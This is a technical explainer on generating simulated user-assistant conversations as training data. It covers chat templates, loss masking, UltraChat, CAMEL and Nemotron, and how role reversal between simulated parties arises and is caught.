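# Simulating user and assistant conversations as training data, and keeping the two roles distinct

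## What a simulated conversation is and how it is used in training

A simulated conversation is a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant in which a language model writes both sides. Developers produce these conversations in bulk and train chat assistants on them. UltraChat and CAMEL are two early large examples. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built UltraChat by having two copies of ChatGPT write to each other, producing about 1.5 million conversations.

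The model that plays the user was usually trained to be an assistant, and it tends to revert to acting like one. A conversation in which the simulated user starts giving advice is poor material for teaching an assistant how to treat users. Much of the skill in simulating conversations is in preventing this or catching it before training starts.

### Base models, assistants and the chat template

Every chat assistant starts out as a pre-trained model, also called a base model. It has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because questions often come in lists. An instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

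Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the difference. It continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. With Lambert's companion code, a reader can watch the change in a small open model. At first, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it responds to the same prompts with short answers that stop where they should.

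Those role markers are part of the chat template. A language model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, so the template wraps each message in special tokens that name its role and mark its end. The usual roles are user, assistant and system, the last of which holds standing instructions that the user neither writes nor sees. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces the end marker. The template that Lambert prints also raises an error if user and assistant messages don't alternate, but it checks only the labels, so a message that reads exactly like an assistant's will pass if it is labeled as the user's.

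A turn is one message from either party, and an exchange is a user turn plus the assistant's reply. Papers often use "turn" to mean a whole exchange, so a "five-turn" conversation may contain ten messages.

### Which tokens count in training

In an invented conversation of four messages, a nurse writes, "just moved to night shifts and cant sleep in the daytime, any tips?" The assistant suggests a dark room, a fixed bedtime and no coffee in the second half of the shift. The nurse answers, "rooms dark already, its the drilling next door at 10 that wakes me." The assistant recommends earplugs, a fan for steady noise, and asking the neighbour which days the work will run.

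Fine-tuning on this conversation should teach a model to write the assistant's two messages. Nobody needs it to write the nurse's. Developers therefore use loss masking: the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, adds up only over the assistant's tokens. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the work that introduced the Tülu models, give a formula that amounts to this:

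$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ belongs to an assistant turn} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the conversation, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that token. The loss is larger when the model gives the assistant's words a lower probability. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a chat model for Luganda, divides the sum by the number of counted tokens so that the loss does not grow just because the replies are long.

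The table applies the mask to the nurse's conversation, with round token counts for illustration.

| Stretch of the sequence | Tokens | Counted if every reply counts | Counted if only the last reply counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first message, with its markers | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First reply and its end marker | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Nurse's second message, with its markers | 20 | 0 | 0 |
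| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reply and its end marker | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Whole conversation | 132 | 90 | 40 |

According to Lambert, both of the right-hand columns are common practice. Wang and colleagues count every reply, while *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), on dialogue between personas, counts only the final turn. A developer who prefers the final-turn rule can still "unroll" a conversation into several examples, each ending at a different reply. The nurse's conversation gives two examples, which together count the same 90 tokens.

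The sum includes the end marker because a model has to learn when to stop. Published templates do not mark where a reply begins and ends, so training code has to work out the boundaries. The code described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) renders the conversation once up to the start of the reply and once in full, then takes the difference as the reply. It aborts if a template does not allow the comparison.

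Masked tokens stay in the context $t_{<j}$, so the model still conditions on the nurse's complaint about the drilling and learns what to say in response. Masking keeps the assistant from learning to write like its users, but it doesn't protect the assistant from a user turn that makes no sense.

### Why developers synthesise the conversations

Good multi-turn data is scarcer than it looks. Wang and colleagues compared twelve instruction datasets in 2023, and nine of them averaged one exchange per conversation. ChatGPT generated one of the other three, Baize.

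Paying people to produce conversations is possible but slow. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports paying $7.50 per maths-tutoring conversation and $6.50 per document-writing conversation, and about $10,000 for annotation in total. Volunteers cost less but need a lot of organising. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) drew on more than 13,000 volunteers, who completed over 625,000 small tasks to produce some 10,000 conversation trees, each consisting of an opening message and its branching replies. Neither approach comes close to producing a million conversations.

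Logs of real use do reach that scale. The best known come from *WildChat* (2024), a project that ran public chatbots on OpenAI's models and asked users for consent to publish what they typed. Privacy is the obvious trouble. The project stripped out names and addresses automatically, yet *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that later studies still found sensitive material, which the project then had to scrub. People tell chatbots a lot. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) counts personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages, and Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. (Both works report a cohort of 1,057, so the two figures may well describe the same logs.)

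The logs also cover languages, conversation lengths and subjects unevenly, so a developer who wants ten thousand long conversations about sleep and shift work will not find them there. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) reports that more than half of WildChat's interactions are in English, as are over 60% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), over 60% of WildChat conversations and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations end after one exchange. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) merged the two collections and kept only longer English conversations that stayed on one task within a handful of chosen subjects. This left 93 conversations on general health, 64 on job applications and 52 on data science.

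A model can write a set of simulated conversations within a day, for very little money. Lambert judges that for instruction data synthetic generation "has largely won", because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. He also notes the common worry about model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output can narrow the range of what it writes. The danger is greatest with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, which is what a careless simulated dataset contains.

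### The generation loop

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, define the basic task as drawing a participant's next message from a probability distribution that depends on the conversation so far and on that participant's private context. For a user and an assistant this comes to two draws, taken in alternation:

$$u_t \sim P_{\text{user}}(\,\cdot \mid z, h_t), \qquad a_t \sim P_{\text{assistant}}(\,\cdot \mid h_t, u_t)$$

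In the $t$-th exchange, $u_t$ is the user turn, $a_t$ is the reply, and $h_t$ is the conversation before that exchange. The intent $z$ is what the user wants from the conversation. The simulated user is the model that writes $u_t$, together with its prompt. Only the simulated user sees $z$. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that this is realistic, because people seldom state everything they want at the outset and no single message could hold all of it.

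As a program, the loop is short.

```
for each conversation wanted:
    intent  = choose_intent()
    history = empty list
    repeat at most MAX_EXCHANGES times:
        message = simulated_user(intent, history)
        if message is the end signal:
            leave the inner loop
        add message to history, labelled "user"
        reply = assistant(history)        # the intent stays hidden
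        add reply to history, labelled "assistant"
    store(intent, history)
```

The program could produce the nurse's conversation as follows. It picks an intent: a nurse new to night shifts wants to sleep through the day and refuses to take sleeping pills. The simulated user receives this intent and an empty history, and writes the opening complaint. The assistant sees only the complaint and replies with advice about the dark room, the bedtime and the coffee. On the second pass, the simulated user responds to this advice by bringing up the drilling, and the assistant answers. On the third pass, the simulated user judges that the nurse has what she came for and produces the end signal, and the program stores the four messages. The pills never came up, but if the assistant had suggested them, the intent would have given the simulated user grounds to object.

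Published versions differ mostly in details, such as when the conversation stops. Suh and colleagues stop at the end signal or after five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) stops at the end signal, after four replies, or when the simulated user's context window is full. Some developers skip the loop. *TurnWise* (2026) starts from a seed prompt and generates the later user turns independently of one another, as paraphrases or related questions. This saves money and keeps the conversation from drifting, but a user turn written this way cannot react to a reply.

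### The same conversation with one bad turn

Suppose the first exchange goes as before, and the simulated user then writes: "Daytime sleep is hard for many shift workers. Earplugs or a fan can help, and try to keep the same bedtime on days off. Would you like me to draw up a sleep schedule?"

The message is still labeled "user", but its general remark, tips and closing offer are all typical of an assistant. This is role reversal, in which a message is written from the other party's role. The assistant model now has to reply to an offer of help, and it may well write "Yes please, I finish at seven." The two models have then swapped roles, and each later message makes the other model more likely to stay in the wrong one.

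Role reversal is a long-standing problem in simulated conversations. Ding and colleagues (2023) called it "role exchange" and observed it when the model playing the user received only the dialogue history. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hotel booking in which the customer's agent begins to talk like the hotel's agent and proposes a package, which the hotel's agent accepts without objecting. No human takes part in the simulation, and a human on either side would probably have asked what was going on.

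The bad message is masked, so the assistant in training does not learn to write it. But "Yes please, I finish at seven" is an assistant turn, so every token of it counts toward the loss. The first reply, about the dark room, is still good, so a developer who trains on every reply gets some value from the conversation. A developer who trains on only the last reply, without unrolling the conversation, uses only text that comes after the bad message.

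### Datasets, live training and evaluation

*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies three main uses for simulated users: generating training data, serving as the environment for reinforcement learning, and testing finished systems. The same loop can run in all three, but they differ in what happens to the conversation afterwards.

A fixed dataset is the simplest case. The program stores the conversations, and a developer cleans them, for example by deleting the nurse's bad turn. The developer then uses them for supervised fine-tuning, possibly of a different model from the one that wrote the replies. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) adds a selection step in which the assistant writes several replies at each turn, a scoring function ranks them, and the best go into the fine-tuning set. The rankings also yield pairs of better and worse replies for preference training.

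In live reinforcement learning, the assistant changes as the conversations happen. It talks to the simulated user, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Suh and colleagues had two LLM judges (language models asked to grade) score each whole conversation from 0 to 10. The judges, unlike the assistant, were shown the simulated user's intent, so they could tell whether the assistant had worked out what the user wanted. Using a simulated user also spares real people from dealing with an assistant that still performs poorly. But unless the program screens conversations as they arrive, a reversed role directly affects the score. Such studies provide some of the most direct evidence of how a simulated user affects an assistant. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the choice of simulated user determined whether real people preferred the trained assistant to the one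 it started from.

In evaluation, the developer holds the assistant fixed and measures how well it performs. In *TeachLM* (2025), simulated students talk to the tutor model under test, with 100 conversations for each measurement. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, supports its simulated user with two more language models, a checker and a fixer. A compliant simulated user skews evaluation results too. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* that simulated users tend to continue until the task is done, whereas real users get confused or lose trust and leave, so an agent gets credit for successes it would not otherwise have had. Evaluation uses the same conversation loop as training, so evaluation studies are good evidence of how simulated users misbehave and how often. They don't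 establish how much harm the same turns would do in a training set.

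## UltraChat and CAMEL from start to finish

CAMEL appeared in March 2023 and UltraChat in May 2023. Both used OpenAI's ChatGPT models from that spring. Current models are much better, so how often the old ones slipped out of role is a poor guide to what a developer will see today. The designs have stayed more relevant, because later developers copied some parts and repaired others. Anyone who knows these two pipelines will recognise most of the parts in newer ones.

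### UltraChat's opening lines

The easiest way to get a conversation out of ChatGPT is to ask for the whole script at once. Ding and colleagues tried this and found the results acceptable but thin. They print two dialogues that begin with the same question about the health benefits and risks of coffee. In the one written as a single script, the user follows up with "How much coffee is considered moderate?" and each answer is a short paragraph. In the other, which two models wrote by taking turns, the user loves a morning coffee but gets jittery from it, and the first answer lists five benefits, five risks and seven tips.

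Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the human feedback OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. That training presumably improves a model's answers to a user, but a model writing a script isn't answering anyone. One pair of dialogues can't establish this. A longer answer also isn't always a better one, and the jittery coffee drinker sounds more like a person.

UltraChat put most of its effort into varying the opening lines of its conversations, because the opening line sets the subject of everything that follows. To protect privacy, it used no messages from real people. Instead, it divided requests into three sectors and had ChatGPT expand a small amount of starting material in each.

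| Sector | Starting material | How the team multiplied it | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the world | 30 broad topics and 10,000 Wikidata entities | Subtopics, then questions, then further questions based on those | About 500,000 |
| Creation and writing | 20 types of text, such as emails, poems and legal documents | Instructions for each type, about 80% of which ChatGPT then made more detailed | At least about 470,000, by subtraction from the final total |
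| Assistance with existing material | 100,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text | Five instructions for each passage | 500,000 |

For the first sector, ChatGPT named 30 topics, among them travel, money and mindfulness, and then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, or 900 to 1,500 in total. It wrote ten questions per subtopic and ten more from each of those questions, so the 30 topics yielded between 99,000 and 165,000 questions.

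The rest came from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. The team took the 10,000 entities that Wikipedia articles mention most often. For each, it generated five general questions, "followed by" ten more specific ones and twenty that resemble the original but concern something else. This could mean ten and twenty per entity, which gives 350,000 questions in total, or per general question, which gives 1.55 million. The second is more likely, because the team says it filtered and sampled to reach 500,000, and the first would have left almost nothing to discard.

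For the third sector, the team needed passages of many kinds, and it sorted them by web address. It picked keywords by hand for each of the 20 text types and looked for them in the address of each page, so that an address containing "recipe", say, would mark a passage as a recipe. ChatGPT then wrote five instructions per passage, and one of seven fixed templates joined passage and instruction into a single message. In one template, the passage comes first and the words "Based on the passage above" introduce the instruction. (The preprint of May 2023 gives 10,000 passages, which at five instructions each would make only 50,000 opening lines. The version published that December corrects this to 100,000.)

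All this variety is in the first message. An opening line about coffee sets the topic but doesn't indicate why the person is asking or what would satisfy them. The simulated user makes those up during the conversation, if at all.

### UltraChat's simulated user and the cleaning

After the opening line, the two copies of ChatGPT took turns for three to seven exchanges. When the copy playing the user was given only the conversation history, it tended to fall into the "role exchange" described earlier. The published version of the paper renames this "role confounding".

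To fix this, the team told the simulated user more about its part. Along with the conversation history, it received a prompt that gave it one of several personalities. In the first sector, the team also instructed it to write concise, meaningful messages that took account of the conversation so far. In the writing sector, the team repeatedly reminded it that the purpose of the conversation was to produce a piece of writing and then refine it. This reminder is the closest thing to an intent in UltraChat, and it is the same for every conversation in the sector.

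The paper's appendix contains the prompts for scoring the finished model but not the ones for the simulated user, so later researchers could adopt the idea of a personality prompt but not its exact wording. Ding and colleagues also don't report how often the models slipped out of their roles before and after they added that prompt.

After generating the conversations, the team applied a general filtering step, for which they give no criteria, and removed excessive politeness to make the users more realistic. According to the preprint, they cut "Thank you" and "Thanks" from the user's side and the "You're welcome" that followed from the assistant's. This also helps the training set in a way they do not mention, because "You're welcome" is an assistant turn and could otherwise count towards the loss.

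The finished dataset contains 1,468,352 dialogues. They average 3.8 exchanges (the paper's "turns"), or between seven and eight messages. Since the minimum is three exchanges, this average implies that most dialogues end early in the permitted range. The average dialogue is 1,467 tokens long. Dialogues in Baize, the earlier dataset that ChatGPT wrote by talking to itself, average 3.1 exchanges but only 294 tokens. UltraChat's dialogues are five times as long mainly because each message is about six times as long, at 309 tokens compared with 53 in Baize.

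### How good the UltraChat dialogues are

ChatGPT rated the coherence of a sample of 10,000 dialogues at 9.06 out of 10, the same score it gave Baize. A model's rating of its own output is weak evidence, and the tie suggests that the scale didn't detect much difference between datasets.

The human ratings are more useful. Two trained annotators independently scored 500 dialogues, 300 from the first sector and 100 from each of the others, spending about ten minutes on each. They gave each assistant reply 0, 0.5 or 1 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Then they scored the whole dialogue for coherence, which covers both parties, and for consistency, which means the assistant doesn't contradict itself.

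| Sector | Helpful | Coherent | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the world | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Creation and writing | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| Assistance with existing material | 0.893 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

All the scores are close to the maximum, so the differences between sectors are small. Ding and colleagues guided the simulated user more tightly in the second and third sectors, which scored lower on coherence and consistency, and they conclude that tighter control makes the conversations less natural. But the sectors also differ in what the user asks for. A model has more chances to become incoherent or inconsistent when revising a legal document over several exchanges than when answering questions about coffee, and they didn't run any sector both with and without the extra guidance. The annotators also agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.358 (1 is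 perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce). The trade-off may well be real, but this comparison can't separate the effect of guidance from the effect of task difficulty.

The low helpfulness score in the third sector is easier to explain, because the simulated user often asked for information that the passage did not contain and the assistant had to say so. Real people may also do this with an article they have just pasted in, so some of these exchanges are good training material. Their value depends on how often the assistant admits that the answer is missing rather than making one up. The sector's high honesty score (0.983) suggests that it usually admitted this.

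A year later, in *PlatoLM*, Kong, Fan and colleagues made the broader complaint that when ChatGPT is instructed to play the user, as in Baize and UltraChat, the conversations depend too heavily on their seeds, cover too few topics, sound less human and lack real give-and-take over several exchanges. The dependence on seeds follows from UltraChat's design, since its simulated user has little besides the opening line to work from. The claim about topics is harder to accept as stated, because UltraChat had the second most varied topics of the eight datasets that Ding and colleagues measured, behind GPT4ALL, which consists of single exchanges. Its conversations could still cover many topics between them without exploring any one in much depth.

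### CAMEL's roles and tasks

In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues started from a different problem. They had noticed that ChatGPT could do complicated work only if a person kept steering it, and they wanted a second model to do the steering. Their simulated user therefore acts as a manager, breaking a task into steps and giving them to the assistant one by one. The training data is partly a by-product of completing the task.

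A CAMEL conversation needs two roles and a task. In the example that runs through the paper, the user is a stock trader, the assistant is a Python programmer, and the starting idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market. For the large dataset, which they call AI Society, a model supplied all three ingredients:

1. One prompt asked for roles that an assistant could play with its expertise, and the team kept 50.
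2. Another asked for the most common and diverse groups of internet users or occupations, which gave 50 user roles.
3. For every pairing of the two, a third prompt asked for ten tasks on which that assistant could help that user.

That makes 50 × 50 × 10 = 25,000 conversations. A companion dataset for programming replaces the roles with programming languages and domains. According to Li's slides on the project, *Building AI Society with Agents*, it combined 20 languages, 50 domains and 50 tasks, which makes 50,000 combinations.

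Crossing two lists is easy and guarantees that every role appears equally often. It also produces pairings that no one would seek out, and the task prompt still has to yield a joint task for each of them. The resulting tasks are short and general, so CAMEL adds a step that UltraChat lacks. A third model, the task specifier, receives the idea and both roles, with instructions to make the task more specific within a word limit and to be "creative and imaginative". In the trading bot example, this step added a tool that monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades on the result.

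With the specifier, the simulated user doesn't have to improvise a goal halfway through the conversation. Li and colleagues introduced it because writing a concrete task is hard for someone who doesn't know the field. It is also hard for a model that has to sustain twenty exchanges on "develop a trading bot".

### The CAMEL loop in symbols

Let $P_A$ be the assistant's system prompt and $P_U$ the simulated user's. Giving each prompt to a language model yields two agents, the assistant $A$ and the user $U$. Li and colleagues used the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo, for both. Write $I_t$ for the user's instruction at step $t$, $S_t$ for the assistant's solution, and $M_t$ for everything up to that step:

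$$M_t = \{(I_0, S_0), \ldots, (I_t, S_t)\}$$

One more exchange then takes three operations:

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1}), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}$$

The user reads the history and writes an instruction. The assistant reads the same history plus the new instruction and writes a solution. The program adds the pair to the history, and the cycle repeats. In the trading example, $I_0$ tells the programmer to install the necessary Python libraries and $S_0$ lists three of them with the commands to install them. $I_1$ says to import the libraries, and $S_1$ gives the code. (The equations treat $M_t$ as a set, but a program has to keep it as an ordered list, because the models read the exchanges in sequence.)

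This is nearly the generation loop from the previous section, except that there only the simulated user knew the intent. CAMEL puts the specified task in both system prompts, so the assistant knows from the start what the user wants. It never has to ask, guess, or notice that it has misunderstood. A model trained on such conversations therefore gets practice in carrying out instructions but very little in finding out what someone wants.

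### CAMEL's two system prompts, line by line

All the prompt writing in CAMEL happens before the first message, and after that the two models prompt each other. Li and colleagues call this "inception prompting", after the film about planting an idea in someone's mind. Each system prompt is written as if by the other party, so in the programmer's prompt "I" is the trader and "you" is the programmer.

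They give reasons for some of the lines. For the others, the tables below give a likely reason, marked "probably". The first table covers the assistant's prompt.

| Line in the assistant's prompt | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| Never forget which role is yours and which is mine | Losing track of who is speaking to whom |
| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | The assistant takes charge and the user obeys |
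| We share an interest in completing the task, and you must help me | Probably: arguing, or bargaining over who does what |
| Here is the task; "Never forget our task!" | Probably: drifting to another subject |
| I must instruct you, one instruction at a time | Probably: requests too large for one reply |
| Write a specific solution that completes the instruction | Probably: answering some other question |
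| Decline honestly, with reasons, if you cannot or should not do it | Harmful, illegal, false or misleading content |
| Begin with "Solution:" until I say the task is complete | Replies that break the format or stay vague |
| Be specific, with implementations and examples | Promises such as "I will do something" |
| End with "Next request." | The conversation stalling |

The simulated user's prompt mirrors this one as closely as the roles allow.

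| Line in the simulated user's prompt | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| Never forget which role is yours and which is mine | Losing track of who is speaking to whom |
| "Never flip roles! You will always instruct me." | The user starts taking orders |
| We share an interest in the task, and I must help you complete it | Probably: drifting, or doing the work alone |
| Write "Instruction:" and then "Input:", with "None" if there is no input | Data that needs reformatting before fine-tuning |
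| Give one instruction at a time | Probably: requests too large for one reply |
| I must complete your instruction or decline it honestly | Probably: the user solving its own problem |
| "You should instruct me not ask me questions." | Probably: asking what the other party would like |
| Start instructing now | Probably: an exchange of greetings |
| Add nothing except the instruction and its input | Probably: small talk and commentary |
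| Continue until the task is complete, then reply with one fixed word | Thanking and saying goodbye without end |
| Never use that word before my replies have solved the task | Probably: stopping too early |

Several rules appear in both prompts. The trader is told to give instructions, and the programmer is told that the trader will give them. If one model slips out of its role, the other still has the correct roles described in its prompt and may bring the conversation back to them. Repeating a rule within one prompt probably helps too, although Li and colleagues do not report any test in which they removed a line and counted the faults.

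The fixed closing phrase "Next request." replaces the offer or question that often ends a chat assistant's turn, such as "Would you like me to explain further?" Li and colleagues found that questions from the assistant contribute to role reversal. However, "Next request." and the opening "Solution:" are both part of the assistant's turn, so they count towards the loss. Training on the raw text therefore teaches the model to end its answers with "Next request." Developers can easily avoid this by removing both phrases before training.

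### Four faults that Li and colleagues found

Even with all these lines in place, things went wrong. When Li and colleagues went through their generated conversations, they found four recurring faults.

Role flipping, CAMEL's term for role reversal, typically begins when the assistant starts giving instructions, which the simulated user then follows. In the trading example, the programmer would tell the trader to write the next function, and the trader would write it.

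Sometimes the assistant merely repeats the user's instruction. The roles are still in order, but the reply adds nothing. CAMEL calls a similar failure a flake reply, in which the assistant says it will do something and then doesn't do it. A colleague who says "I'll look into it" may then spend the afternoon on the problem, but a language model does no work after it finishes a message, so the work has to be in the message itself.

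The last fault is the endless loop, in which the two models repeatedly thank each other or say goodbye. In some conversations they wrote that they were stuck but still could not stop. Each polite message makes another polite message the most likely continuation, and neither model can simply leave. This is why the simulated user is given a word that ends the conversation, and why Li and colleagues added rules that end it from outside.

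The main text gives examples of these faults but no rates, so we can't tell which is most common. Repeated instructions and empty promises both occur in assistant turns, and CAMEL's typical role reversal begins in one. Assistant turns count towards the loss, so a model trained on uncleaned CAMEL conversations would learn these faults directly. In UltraChat, by contrast, the simulated user leaves its role first, in a turn that is masked from the loss.

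The roles probably slip in different directions because the prompts differ. UltraChat's simulated user began with only the conversation history and little to distinguish it from an assistant, so it reverted to acting like one. CAMEL's simulated user has strict instructions about its role, while the assistant has the whole task in its prompt and can infer the next step. The assistant can then easily announce that step instead of waiting for the user to give it.

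### Open-ended chat and a fixed format

CAMEL's format makes role reversals easy to find. A user turn should begin with "Instruction:" and an assistant turn with "Solution:", so a few lines of code can catch a message with the wrong label. This check misses an assistant turn that begins with "Solution:" and then tells the user what to do next. One of CAMEL's stopping rules also ends the conversation as soon as the assistant gives an instruction. UltraChat has no such labels, so a person or a model has to read the user turns to find any that sound like an assistant's.

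The same format produces users unlike real ones. The nurse from the earlier example wrote that her room was already dark and that the drilling next door woke her at ten. Under CAMEL's rules, she would have to write something like "Instruction: Suggest ways to block construction noise during daytime sleep. Input: Drilling starts at 10." She can't ask a question, which is what people do most with a chatbot, and she can say that the last suggestion was useless only if she phrases it as an instruction.

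The simulated user would also know too much. In the trading example, a stock trader with no stated knowledge of programming tells a Python programmer to install and import the libraries for sentiment analysis. A real trader would ask for the bot and leave the libraries to the programmer. Because the simulated user's job is to plan the work, the model draws on all its training on software, whatever role it is given. The 50 user roles therefore vary the subject of the conversations more than the kind of person talking.

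Li and colleagues measured the quality of the solutions their conversations produced, and by that standard the method worked. For 100 tasks from AI Society, they had GPT-4 condense each conversation into a final solution, then showed people this solution next to a single reply from gpt-3.5-turbo. Of 453 votes, 76.3% went to CAMEL's solution, 10.4% to the single reply, and the rest were draws. The results were similar when GPT-4 was the judge. Part of CAMEL's advantage may come from the summary, since a stronger model wrote it and the single reply had no such help. The votes also don't measure how realistic the simulated user was, since a conversation can produce a good trading bot even if the user sounds nothing like a trader.

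UltraChat is the better starting point for an assistant that will talk to the public, because its users ask questions, mention their circumstances and follow up on answers. CAMEL's style suits an assistant that will take orders from another program, where messages arrive in a fixed format and both sides share the specification. CAMEL-AI, the open-source organisation that grew out of the project, still distributes role prompts of this kind for that setting in its software library, and its documentation still lists the same four faults as problems for the framework to overcome. Another page of the documentation advertises "zero-role-flip" collaboration but gives no measurement to support the claim.

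### Nemotron-4 340B as an heir to both

A year later, the approach had moved from academic groups to a large company. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a family of 340-billion-parameter models. More than 98% of the data in their alignment stage, where a base model learns to behave as an assistant, was synthetic, and people annotated only about 20,000 examples. NVIDIA credits both UltraChat and CAMEL for its method of generating opening requests, but its system looks much more like UltraChat.

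UltraChat's three sectors reappear as "open Q&A", "writing" and "closed Q&A". A model named broad topics and then subtopics, which came to 3,000 topics when combined with a manually collected list. The model then wrote questions about each topic. These tended to be very short, so a second prompt was used to get versions with more context. Writing requests combined a topic with a type of document, and closed questions again came from C4 passages joined to instructions by fixed templates. A new fourth category, mathematics and programming, began from about 17,000 mathematical keywords and 12,000 from Python. UltraChat had contained no problems meant to exercise reasoning, a gap that Ding and colleagues had acknowledged.

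NVIDIA added real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M to mirror real use more closely. To compare them with its synthetic requests, it had one model answer both sets and scored the answers for helpfulness. The answers to the synthetic requests scored higher on average, and NVIDIA concludes that real users ask harder and more complex things. This fits how the synthetic requests were made, since a model asked for a question about a topic tends to write a clear one that it can answer.

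To make a request into a dialogue, a single model alternated between the two roles for three "turns". NVIDIA calls a question, an answer and a second question a "two-turn" prompt, so three turns should mean three exchanges, or six messages. In the first round, the model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral. In the next, it was an early version of Nemotron that NVIDIA had trained on the first round's data.

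Like Ding and colleagues, NVIDIA found that the user's side needed explicit prompts that set out distinct personalities, but only NVIDIA published the prompts' wording. All three prompts show the conversation so far between a start line and an end line, then ask for a follow-up "in the tone of User" without extraneous words. The normal version adds nothing more, the complex version asks for a complex and diverse question, and the concise version tells the model to be critical and to use "a real-life tone".

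The "personality" prompts don't specify who the user is, what the user knows or what the user wants. A critical tone could belong to a nurse, a stock trader or a teenager. Without a goal, the simulated user can't tell whether an answer has solved its problem, so it always asks another question, and the conversation ends because it has reached the limit of three exchanges.

UltraChat and CAMEL both ask a model to be the user. NVIDIA's prompts give the model a transcript and ask it to write what a user would say next. Their one practical strength is that this is an ordinary writing task, which the model can do without leaving the assistant role it was trained for.

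NVIDIA also kept UltraChat's rule for removing polite phrases, which comes with two examples. One begins "Thank you for", which any user might write. The other begins, roughly, "Sure, I'd be happy to", which is how an assistant accepts a request. If phrases like that were common enough in the user turns to need a cleaning rule, the model playing the user was still sometimes writing as the assistant. The rule may also hide some of the evidence, because if a program deletes only the opening phrase, a reversed message stays in the dataset without its most recognisable part.

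NVIDIA generated these dialogues with greedy sampling, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same history and prompt always produce the same follow-up. After the first message, the only deliberate source of variety is the choice among three tones. The variety of the dialogues therefore depends more on the opening requests.

In the last step, which neither earlier pipeline had, NVIDIA scored each dialogue with its own reward model and dropped those below a set threshold. The reward model is a version of Nemotron trained on 10,000 examples of human preferences, and its final layer outputs five scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum of these can serve as a single score. The report does not state the threshold or the share of dialogues dropped.

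A filter like this should catch many of the faults that Li and colleagues described. A reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness should give a lower score to a reply that repeats the instruction or promises to act later. Role reversal is harder to catch because all five scores measure the quality of an answer. If the user starts giving advice, the assistant's fluent reply may still look helpful, correct and coherent. NVIDIA does not report checking whether the score falls when the user's side of the conversation goes wrong.

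## Setting the opening request, the intent and the persona

The simulated users in UltraChat and Nemotron had no goals of their own. To give a simulated user a goal, a developer chooses the opening request, the intent behind it, and the persona before the first message. The persona describes who the user is and how they write. All three have to be consistent with each other. For example, an opening request for help with algebra homework makes little sense if the user is a retired surgeon who wants advice on a tax return.

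### What real sessions look like

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives simulations a target to imitate, based on 16,000 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents that use software tools. In 75.9% of the sessions, the user wrote at least two messages, and the median for these multi-turn sessions was ten. Users corrected the agent in 38.7% of the multi-turn sessions. Their messages were short, with a median of 82 characters.

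A quarter of the sessions came from a public collection of coding work and another quarter from public recordings of computer use. The other half were internal logs from an assistant deployed by Xiaomi, the company behind the project, so outsiders can't check them.

The correction rate is only approximate, though it is reported to a decimal place. Lv and colleagues counted a correction whenever a message after the first contained an expression from a list that includes "wrong", "error", "fix" and "try again". In a coding session, "fix the login error" may just be the next task. Under this rule, sessions with a single user message should also have no corrections, yet they report 2.0% for those.

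Ordinary chats, such as those in WildChat, are also much shorter, so ten user turns would be a strange norm for a general chatbot's training set. The numbers probably carry over less well than the users' habits of writing short messages, leaving out things that turn out to matter, and objecting when a reply misses the point.

### Where the opening request comes from

The simplest method is to have the simulated user write the opening request from its intent. This requires no logs, but the openings sound alike. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared the vocabulary of 2,000 openings per model, using a score that rises as openings share fewer words. Real people's openings scored 94%, GPT-4o's 74% and GPT-4o mini's 66%.

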